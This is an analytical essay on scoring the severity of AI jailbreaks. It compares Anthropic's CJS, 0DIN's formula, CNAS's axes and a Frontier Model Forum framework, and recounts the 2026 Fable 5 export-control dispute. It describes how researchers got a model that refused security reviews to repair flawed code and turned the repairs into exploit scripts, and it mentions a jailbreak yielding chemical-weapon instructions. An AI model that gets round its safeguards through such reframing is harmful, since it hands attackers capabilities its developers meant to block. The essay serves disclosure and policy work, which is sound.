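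Attackers may also be gaining new abilities. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, and the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The earlier finding that attackers were doing nothing new was based on the tools they had in the autumn. A jailbreak that let them use models like the two that solved the test could increase both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. If the gang made 200 attempts a year and 30% succeeded, it would have 60 successes, compared with two when it worked by hand.

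## Combining the findings into a severity level

A developer who receives a new jailbreak report has to decide within hours or days how urgently to act, and estimating expected harm usually takes longer than that. Several organisations have proposed quicker methods, in which a rater judges the jailbreak on a few factors and combines the results. These methods can rank the same jailbreaks very differently, mainly because they give uplift different weights.

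### The four axes of CJS

Anthropic's CJS has four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real problem.

Anthropic calls uplift "capability gain." The rater scores it first, because a zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-0 finding is a harmless SQL injection (a way of slipping commands into a website's database) taken from common tutorials. Saving attackers a material amount of time, expertise or money also counts as a gain, so capability gain covers throughput uplift as well as new abilities.

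Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero, but a zero here doesn't end the scoring. Anthropic counts breadth because an attacker can use a broad technique on many targets, and because a broad technique is more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization covers the effort and skill that someone who knows the technique needs to run an attack. A jailbreak scores low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try.

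Discoverability gets the full score if the technique is public, or so easy to find that it is effectively public. Mitchell describes a middle level for techniques that standard red-teaming (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) would find. The score is zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

That "and/or" could produce conflicting scores. If a trusted researcher finds a very easy jailbreak and tells only the developer, one reading gives it the full score and the other gives it zero. The full score is safer, because someone else could find the same jailbreak at any time.

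### From the sum to a level

The rater adds the four scores and converts the sum to a level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). The examples below assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and that sums of 1 to 4 are Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 16 Critical. These bands are illustrative and are not Anthropic's cut-offs.

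Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the last. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, and averaging levels would be badly misleading. One CJS-4 and three CJS-1 jailbreaks have an average level of 1.75, lower than the average of 2 for four CJS-2 jailbreaks. But if a CJS-1 counts as one unit of seriousness, the first group totals 128 units and the second only 20.

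The calculated level is a floor. Raters can raise it if they think the axes understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's suggested reasons for raising a level include:

- The jailbreak has produced something that needs a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick fix, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental in how the model works.
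- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with another one that the developer hasn't fixed yet.

The second reason accounts for how long a jailbreak will keep working, which none of the axes measures. If a jailbreak would add $200,000 of harm spread evenly over a year, blocking it after two weeks cuts that to about $8,000.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

The industry's current proposal, a framework the Frontier Model Forum released in November 2026, still grades a jailbreak on a few separate factors. Ferreira's headline lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three CJS axes.

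Discoverability isn't in that list, though a headline needn't name every factor, and ease of deployment might cover it. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out of a severity score, as CVSS does, because a jailbreak can become public overnight without otherwise changing. But developers need to respond faster once it is public.

The Forum has also committed to testing the framework. It plans to try the framework on a range of jailbreaks and check how closely separate assessors agree, and whether the jailbreaks they rate higher really are more dangerous. The second check is much harder because it needs an independent measure of risk to compare the ratings with. The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026, after which it will issue an updated version.

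### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which pays researchers bounties for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 using its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargetability + 0.30 × fidelity)

Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1. The first is the share of tested AI companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and the second is the share of tested models it works on. Retargetability is the share of tested subjects the jailbreak works on, or zero if nobody can adapt it to a new subject. Fidelity is the average quality of the answers.

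In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

The result depends on which models the tester chooses. A tester who had tried only the seven models the jailbreak worked on, from the same three vendors, would have given the same jailbreak 8.4. Raters can avoid this by agreeing on a fixed list of models. 0DIN caps the counts at 6 vendors and 15 models.

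The formula is a good measure of how widely a jailbreak works but a poor measure of how much harm it could do. It counts every subject equally, although 0DIN says the score reflects how dangerous the outputs are. 0DIN's five standardised tests cover methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and reproducing a passage from the first Harry Potter book. A jailbreak that works only for the nerve agent gets the same score as one that works only for the Harry Potter passage, as long as both affect the same models with the same fidelity. The formula would also give 7.0 to a jailbreak that worked on every model and subject but produced nothing useful. 0DIN's bounty thresholds should prevent this, since they require a quality score of at least 70% on four of the tests and 80% on the fifth.

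There is no term for uplift over a baseline either. The closest thing is a rule that the jailbreak must affect at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, which 0DIN considers too willing to break content policies. This rule excludes some jailbreaks that add little to what an attacker could get from a permissive model, but it doesn't exclude jailbreaks that produce a detailed answer anyone could copy from a textbook.

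JEF's main advantage is that software can do most of the scoring. According to *JEF Framework Expansion*, published in March 2026, anyone can install the scoring package with a single command. By then, 0DIN had expanded it from four scoring modules to seven attributes, because a year of reports had shown attackers reusing one technique on many subjects. Those reports support counting retargetability, but they don't show that it deserves the same weight as fidelity.

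### The CNAS axes

CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use, and they aren't limited to hacking:

| Axis | Lowest step | Highest step |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for a single prompt | Works for many prompts in several fields |
| Depth | Works for one exchange with the model | Works for long tasks by an agent |
| Unlocks | Gives low-severity or already available help | Could cause severe harm otherwise out of reach |
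| Diffusion | One sophisticated team has it | The prompt itself is public |

CJS has no direct equivalent of depth, so a rater has to reflect it in capability gain or breadth. Recording depth separately is useful because a jailbreak that gets one answer past the safeguards may fail partway through a long attack.

The CNAS "unlocks" axis combines how harmful the output is with whether attackers could get it elsewhere. The "diffusion" axis combines finding a jailbreak with reproducing it. It distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a finished prompt, because most people couldn't use a technique from a description, but anyone can paste in a prompt.

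There is no formula for combining the axes. CNAS recommends that officials match their response to the whole assessment, with stronger and faster action for higher risks. This avoids false precision, but two officials could respond very differently to the same four judgements.

### Three invented jailbreaks

The differences between the schemes are easiest to see with examples.

The "public prompt" is on a popular forum. It works on the first attempt on every major developer's models and on almost any subject, but the hacking help it gives is only slightly better than what attackers can get from a free model.

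The "secret technique" took a trusted researcher months to find, and only the researcher and the developer know it. With skilled prompting and many retries, it gets one model to find a particular type of flaw in industrial control systems as well as the best specialists could.

The "middling jailbreak" circulates among a few groups of hobbyists. It usually takes several tries, works on a handful of hacking tasks and saves a competent hacker some time.

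None of the five 0DIN tests involves hacking, so the 0DIN scores below assume that it would grade hacking answers in the same way. They also assume the following results:

| | Vendors | Models | Subjects | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt | 6 of 6 | 12 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 80% |
| Secret technique | 1 of 6 | 1 of 15 | Not retargetable | 95% |
| Middling jailbreak | 3 of 6 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 75% |

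The schemes then give these ratings:

| | Public prompt | Secret technique | Middling jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS capability gain | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| CJS breadth | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| CJS ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| CJS discoverability | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **CJS sum** | **13** | **6** | **8** |
| CJS level with the illustrative bands | Critical | Medium | Medium |
| **0DIN score** | **9.1** | **3.4** | **5.3** |
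| CNAS universality | Many prompts, several fields | One kind of prompt | Many prompts, one field |
| CNAS depth | Long conversations | Long agent tasks | Long conversations |
| CNAS unlocks | Mostly available already | Severe and out of reach | In between |
| CNAS diffusion | Prompt is public | One team | Groups sharing methods |

The public prompt ranks first and the secret technique last under both CJS and 0DIN. On the Frontier Model Forum's three reported factors, the public prompt has a small gain, wide scope and easy deployment, and the secret technique is the opposite on all three, so their order would depend on how much weight the rater gives to gain. Leaving out discoverability wouldn't by itself change which jailbreak ranks first, because if a rater added only the first three CJS axes, the public prompt would score 9 and the other two would score 6 each.

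The CNAS axes don't rank the three cases, because none scores at least as high as another on every axis. They do suggest different responses. Officials could keep the secret technique confidential while the developer works on a fix, and quietly help the operators of the vulnerable equipment. Those steps wouldn't help much against the public prompt, which every developer would need to patch.

### Comparing the ratings with expected harm

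*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will happen and estimating its consequences.

Benchmarks of hacking skill cover the first of these and part of the second. CJS covers more because it includes ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how often attacks happen. But it barely covers consequences, which Anthropic mentions only in its description of the top score for capability gain.

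The added-harm formula includes all three. With invented figures for one year:

| | Public prompt | Secret technique | Middling jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who try | 10,000 | 0.5 on average | 200 |
| Rise in success rate | 0.1 points | 40 points | 5 points |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $50 million | $100,000 |
| **Added harm** | **$200,000** | **$10 million** | **$1 million** |

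The figure of 0.5 attackers is based on the assumptions that there is a 10% chance that the secret technique leaks or somebody else finds it, and that five expert teams would use it if that happened.

These figures exactly reverse the order under CJS and 0DIN. The size of the gap is wrong too. The public prompt scores seven points more than the secret technique on CJS. If each CJS level covers four points and is five times as serious as the level below, that makes the public prompt about 17 times as serious, but by expected harm it is one fiftieth as serious.

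The result depends heavily on the chance of a leak. If that chance were below 1%, the secret technique would add less harm than the middling jailbreak, and below 0.2% it would add less than the public prompt. Complete trust in the researcher could justify ranking the secret technique last, except that nobody can be that sure no one else will find it.

CJS does respond sensibly if the secret technique becomes public. Discoverability rises from 0 to 4, which raises the sum from 6 to 10 and the level from Medium to High. On the same assumption, High is five times as serious as Medium. Expected harm rises tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million, even if only the same five teams use the technique.

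A careful rater could also use discretion to correct the secret technique's rating to Critical before any leak, since Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include new, hard-to-find critical flaws, even when the technique is narrow. Raters cannot lower the public prompt's rating, because its sum of 13 sets a floor. It stays Critical even if every rater agrees that it will do little harm.

### Adding and multiplying

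Expected harm is a product of quantities, but their scores can be added if each point on an axis stands for a fixed multiple of harm. Adding points then has the same effect as multiplying the quantities, just as multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives a number with two plus three zeros. Anthropic's exponential levels fit this approach.

CJS counts all points equally, which is a problem when a point represents a much larger difference in harm on one axis than on another. The secret technique scores three points higher than the public prompt on capability gain. In the harm table, it raises the success rate by 400 times as much and does 2,500 times as much damage per success. Together these make a millionfold difference, or a factor of 100 per point. The public prompt scores ten points higher in total on the other axes and has 20,000 times as many attackers, a factor of only about 2.7 per point.

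Other ways of combining the same scores give different results:

| Rule | Public prompt | Secret technique | Middling jailbreak | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add all four axes (CJS) | 13 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Multiply all four axes | 64 | 0 | 16 | 256 |
| Multiply gain by the sum of the other three | 12 | 8 | 12 | 48 |
| Add all four, but count gain seven times | 19 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

Multiplying all four is the worst of these rules, because it gives a score of zero to any jailbreak that one person keeps secret, however dangerous it is. Multiplying gain by the sum of the other three is better. It gives the public prompt a quarter of the highest possible score rather than four fifths, but it still ranks the secret technique last.

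Only the last rule matches the order by expected harm. To rank the middling jailbreak above the public prompt, it has to weight gain more than six times as heavily as each of the other axes. That weight comes from invented figures, so it would be foolish to build it into a standard. But the example shows that equal weights are a strong assumption, and Anthropic's draft gives no evidence for them.

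A better way to choose weights may be to follow the example of CVSS. FIRST's experts sorted real flaws by severity, then tuned the formula to match. Experts could do the same for CJS with past jailbreaks, including some that score high on gain and low on everything else. They could also skip the formula and rank the combinations of scores directly, as CVSS 4.0 does. Four axes with five steps each give 625 combinations, but the 125 with zero gain need no ranking. Sorting the other 500 would take work, though experts could group similar ones first, as they did for CVSS 4.0.

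### The drop from slight gain to none

If the free model in the example gets a little better, the public prompt's capability gain falls from 1 to 0. The prompt's CJS level then falls from Critical to None, although expected harm falls by only $200,000.

A rule like this is necessary because trivial jailbreaks are often public, easy and broad. Without it, a prompt that gave attackers nothing new could still score 12 out of 16. Stopping when uplift is zero also means raters don't have to test how broadly an unimportant jailbreak works.

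The severity level depends too heavily on the hardest distinction to make. A rater can usually tell a huge gain from a small one, but Hong and colleagues couldn't tell a small gain from none even with a large laboratory trial. Two raters who nearly agree about the public prompt could therefore end up four levels apart.

The one-way floor makes this worse. It usefully prevents a developer from arguing for a lower rating after the scoring, but it also gives a developer who wants a low rating a strong reason to argue during the scoring that the gain is zero, since that finding alone decides the rating.

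A cap would make the drop smaller. For example, the calculated level could be limited to one above the capability gain score, so a gain of 1 would allow at most Medium and a gain of 2 at most High. The public prompt would then be Medium, like the other two jailbreaks, and raters could raise the secret technique above them at their discretion. If the public prompt's gain fell from 1 to 0, it would drop two levels instead of four.

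The cap could underrate a jailbreak that gives each attacker little but lets them attack far more often, as with the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described. Raters could correct for this by scoring a large time saving as a large gain, which Anthropic's definition allows, or by raising the final level.

### Whether the scale extends to biology

CJS is a scale for hacking, and developers already assess biology separately when they judge whole models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology, based on discussions between its member companies and biosafety experts. That threshold marks when a model's abilities may call for more safeguards, so developers can't use it to rank jailbreaks by severity.

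Discoverability would work equally well in biology, because a public prompt is equally easy to find whatever its subject. Capability gain would also work, but the baseline would be textbooks, published papers and laboratory services instead of scanners and exploit tools.

Breadth would be harder to apply to biology. Under CJS, a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. A jailbreak that helps with only one pathogen would be the equivalent, but one pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. A better measure might be the number of steps in making a weapon that the jailbreak helps with. That would keep Anthropic's point about multi-step attacks without assuming that an attacker needs many targets.

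Ease of weaponization causes the opposite problem. On this axis, Anthropic measures skill with language models and how much of the work the model does. An agent that writes an exploit can often run it too, so writing a good prompt may be most of the work in hacking. In biology, the attacker still has to grow, test and release a pathogen, however good the prompt is.

A jailbreak might give expert-level help with one dangerous pathogen, work on the first try and turn up in standard red-teaming. A rater applying CJS literally might give it 4 for gain, 0 for breadth, 4 for ease and 2 for discoverability, for a total of 10, or High. The 0 is too low given the harm one pathogen could do, the 4 for ease is too high given the laboratory work that remains, and there's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

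The 0DIN and CNAS schemes already cover biology. 0DIN tests for help with anthrax but gives that test no more weight than one involving a copyrighted novel. The CNAS axes directly rate how severe the harm could be, so they transfer best to biology, although officials would still need guidance on what each step on an axis means there.

Developers could keep the five CJS levels and write new scoring rules for biology. They would then have to decide whether "High" means the same amount of expected harm in both fields. If it doesn't, the biology scale should have a different name so that officials don't compare the two scales' levels directly.

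### The case for simple bands

Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that communicating approximate severity is still valuable. Much of that value comes from speed. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A rater can make four rough judgements in an afternoon, whereas SaferAI's model of a single ransomware scenario needed about 50 estimates from each expert.

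Simple levels also give companies and governments a common vocabulary. Resilient Cyber reports that before CVSS became the standard for software, security teams wasted effort translating between incompatible ratings and prioritised inconsistently. Even a flawed common scale can prevent some of that. But the article warns that organisations may treat a severity score as a compliance rule and neglect the actual risks, as many did with CVSS.

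The strongest argument for bands is that they limit the effect of ordinary disagreement. If a second rater scores a jailbreak one point higher on every axis, the sum rises by four and, with the illustrative bands, the level rises by exactly one, provided neither rater scored the gain as zero. But errors in an expected-harm estimate multiply, so even the fiftyfold difference between the secret technique and the public prompt might not be real.

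Still, raters can agree on a rating that is wrong. Every careful rater might give the public prompt 13 points, but if the harm estimates are roughly right, fixing it before the secret technique would still be a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's plan to check ratings against real differences in risk therefore matters more than its check on whether assessors agree.

Publishing the four axis scores next to the level would help in the meantime and take almost no effort. A developer who sees only "Critical" and "Medium" will start with the public prompt. Scores of 1, 4, 4, 4 for that prompt and 4, 1, 1, 0 for the second jailbreak would show that the second gives expert attackers a capability they have never had, so the developer could fix it while it is still secret.

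## Who decides the rating, and what happens when raters disagree

Most people who can score a jailbreak have a stake in the result. A developer would prefer a low rating, a researcher hoping for a bounty would prefer a high one, and a government may have other disputes with the company. In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak took a widely used model offline for nearly three weeks.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

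Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company's staff, the US government, AISI and others had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

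Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review their report, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers turned its repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explained the worry that attackers might use the same process to look for flaws, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

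Nolan (2026) reconstructed the next two days in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about the jailbreak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow. The two sides disagree about what happened in those calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before that.

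The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

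On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that, as conditions, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

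### What each side meant by "serious"

The government relied on the source's standing and the model's power. Sacks described the source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he saw the guardrails as the only barrier between the public and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An administration official said other companies' models didn't pose the same risk because they hadn't reached Mythos's level.

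Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the later decisions in terms of "diversion risks". The phrase appears in the 26 June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and in his 30 June announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that goods end up with people who shouldn't have them. Here it concerns who might get access to a model, which has no direct equivalent in a jailbreak scale.

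Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the model's output. It described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. In its later tests, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled models over findings like this one, nearly all new releases would stop.

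Anthropic's measure is better for the outputs in the report, but the government had reason to ask what else the technique might produce. Testing the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find would have addressed both concerns.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the controls did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar abilities. But Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who signed hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore weak evidence about this jailbreak, though it is good evidence about what attackers could already do.

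### What a shared scale would have settled

The two sides may not have been rating the same evidence. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In the version of its statement that Willison (2026) copied that evening, Anthropic said it had reviewed "the report", but the statement now refers to a report that "we believe" is the basis of the order. CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. If a shared scale had required a written record of the technique, the outputs and the model version, everyone would have known which jailbreak they were arguing about.

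A scale would also have required the comparison with other models that Anthropic ran afterwards. Government testers could have repeated that comparison in a few days.

The parties also needed a public list of what the safeguards were for. Moussouris denied that the finding was a bypass, because asking a model to repair code is ordinary defensive work. Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak that reached only the safety margin. In July Anthropic published a list that classes repairing simple flaws as benign and automatically generating exploits as blocked. By that list, most of what Amazon obtained was benign, but the exploit demonstration looks like something Anthropic meant to block, even if every other model could produce it.

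The severity level would still have depended on whether the jailbreak gave attackers any gain. If it gave them nothing new, as Anthropic argued, its CJS level would be None. Suppose an official instead gave it 1 for gain because Fable 5 works faster than its rivals, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease because of the manual steps, and 4 for discoverability because anybody might think of the request. The sum is 9, which is High with the illustrative bands used earlier. A shared scale would have narrowed the argument to whether the gain was zero or slight, which testers can at least investigate.

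Moussouris also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She meant this as a reason to leave the model unchanged, but under CJS the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise a rating. She was partly right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique but also interrupts more harmless work. In a later post, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs.

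No rating scale could have settled all of the dispute. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said they never raised the matter. Actual use by a hostile state could justify an urgent response, but a rater outside government can't score secret evidence.

A severity rating doesn't determine the response. Two people who both rate a jailbreak High can still disagree about whether to block the technique, restrict the model to known users, or withdraw it from everyone.

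It also would not have removed suspicion about motives. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people trace the order to this dispute and others to Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company. Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes. If either was the real cause, a lower severity rating would not have prevented the order.

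### Developers grade their own models

Most jailbreaks never reach a government, and the developer alone decides how serious they are. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Many rubrics are private, and a finding that one company puts in its top class may barely interest another. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that those developers contest its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

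FAR.AI might well gain work if developers relied more on outsiders. But the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe are a matter of record:

| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Terms in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | Confidentiality covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | No disclosure without express consent, even after a fix |
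| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Open to anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks; no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Any disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

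In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Whoever sets the scope of a bug bounty is also judging severity. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed. Under a rule like that, a jailbreak must be broad to qualify, so a researcher may be unable to submit a narrow technique that gives experts enormous help.

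Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, because anyone can use a working jailbreak that a researcher posts before it is fixed. In software security, researchers traditionally wait out an embargo of a few months and can then publish. Anthropic's weapons programme goes further, as its secrecy terms also cover jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms protect companies' reputations more than the public. There is still reason to withhold the prompt after a fix, because it may work on another company's model or help someone find a new variation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept withholding it, but they want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix, and to tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

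Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three in its vulnerability programme and sends content violations elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's classifier, which it trained in under three weeks, supports their claim for one narrow technique. If Google is right that most fixes are slow, it is more important to learn about dangerous jailbreaks early.

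Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from accepting reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this may explain some of the silence, though they have no direct evidence that a company ignored a report for this reason.

Secrecy also harms safety, because some researchers refuse to sign the confidentiality agreements and post their jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic has written that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

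### How often trained raters agree

Taking the rating away from developers would remove one source of bias, but independent raters also disagree. The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users, with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it, to rate four flaws or weaknesses each under version 3.1.

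The table gives their answers on three metrics. Two of the flaws are cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the victim typically clicks a crafted link, and in the "stored" kind, the code is stored on the site. The last column gives Finn's coefficient, where 0 means almost no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

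| Question | Flaw | Answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over the network? | Chrome browser | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Does the attack come over the network? | Adobe Acrobat | About 40% network, 60% local | 0.21 |
| Does a victim have to do something? | Reflected scripting | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Does a victim have to do something? | Stored scripting | 58% yes | 0.02 |
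| Do the effects spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | About 40% yes, 60% no | 0.04 to 0.08 |

One participant compared asking ten people the last question to getting "10 coin tosses". (CVSS 4.0 drops that metric.)

The formula limits how much such disagreements matter. Take a scripting flaw that requires no account and has Low impact on confidentiality and integrity. Version 3.1 scores it 5.4, 6.1, 6.5 or 7.2, depending on the answers to the last two questions. Three of those scores are Medium and one is High, so raters who disagree on both questions are at most one level apart.

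Raters also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each had rated four items, so the share of individual ratings that changed may be much lower, at about one in four if the changes were independent.

Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experts had told them were troublesome, so their figures overstate disagreement on CVSS as a whole. But an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which mostly used randomly selected flaws, found that 38% of people's ratings fell in a different severity band from the official rating.

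Neither years of using CVSS nor attending FIRST's training courses measurably affected how often participants chose the correct value. The best predictor was knowing how the official documents handle particular cases, although about 30% of participants had never read those documents. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. Even so, the link between knowing those cases and choosing correctly suggests that a jailbreak scale should come with many worked examples, and that raters should have to look at them.

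One participant admitted arbitrarily rating an attack as requiring physical access to bring the score down to what felt right. A developer could do the same with a published jailbreak scale. Requiring a written reason for each score would make this easier to catch.

Most of the evidence on rater agreement about jailbreaks concerns whether an attack worked. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three expert annotators judged whether the model had done what the user asked, not how harmful the response was, and gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. Mu compared automated graders with human labels of attack success, and reported "agreement" rather than "correctness" because the human labels could be wrong.

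Raters will probably agree less on severity than on whether a jailbreak succeeded, because severity takes several judgements and uplift is harder to judge. If two raters gave the same score 80% of the time on each of four axes, independently, they would match on all four only 41% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum plans to compare assessors' ratings, which should give the first real figures. The comparison would be more informative if the assessors included both developers and outsiders, and if some of them rated the same jailbreaks again months later.

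In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 80% of participants considered CVSS useful, although 85% found it inconsistent. A scale can help people sort a long list even if they wouldn't trust it to decide a single contested case, such as the Fable 5 dispute.

### Published rubrics and appeals

Publishing the rubric is the easiest remedy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to be detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a submission qualifies as high-severity. Anthropic has published a draft of such a rubric for hacking. In biology, a detailed rubric could reveal which kinds of help the developer considers most dangerous, so some examples might have to stay private.

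Even with a published rubric, the developer still applies it, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal a rating to an independent expert. If the developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would count in published statistics. Frequent overrides would make the developer look bad, without anyone having to reveal a jailbreak.

The expert has to be acceptable to everyone involved. Moussouris had helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Yet according to an unnamed source cited by Axios, the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", and Anthropic's choice of her may have made relations worse. Developers, researchers and government would do better to agree on a panel before a dispute begins and let it assign the reviewer. The panel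 would also need access to the evidence, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

### A clearinghouse and FLARE-AI

CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It coordinates fixes among the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a similar "Disclosure Coordination Center" for AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a body that also grades each jailbreak against a common rubric, pays bounties from a fund that developers support, and publishes how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

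A clearinghouse could test one jailbreak on every major model and rate it once, so no developer could dismiss it by pointing to a rival. But developers would be paying the body that grades them, and attackers would want to steal its files. It would also have to work faster than the software vulnerability disclosure system it copies, where an embargo can last months.

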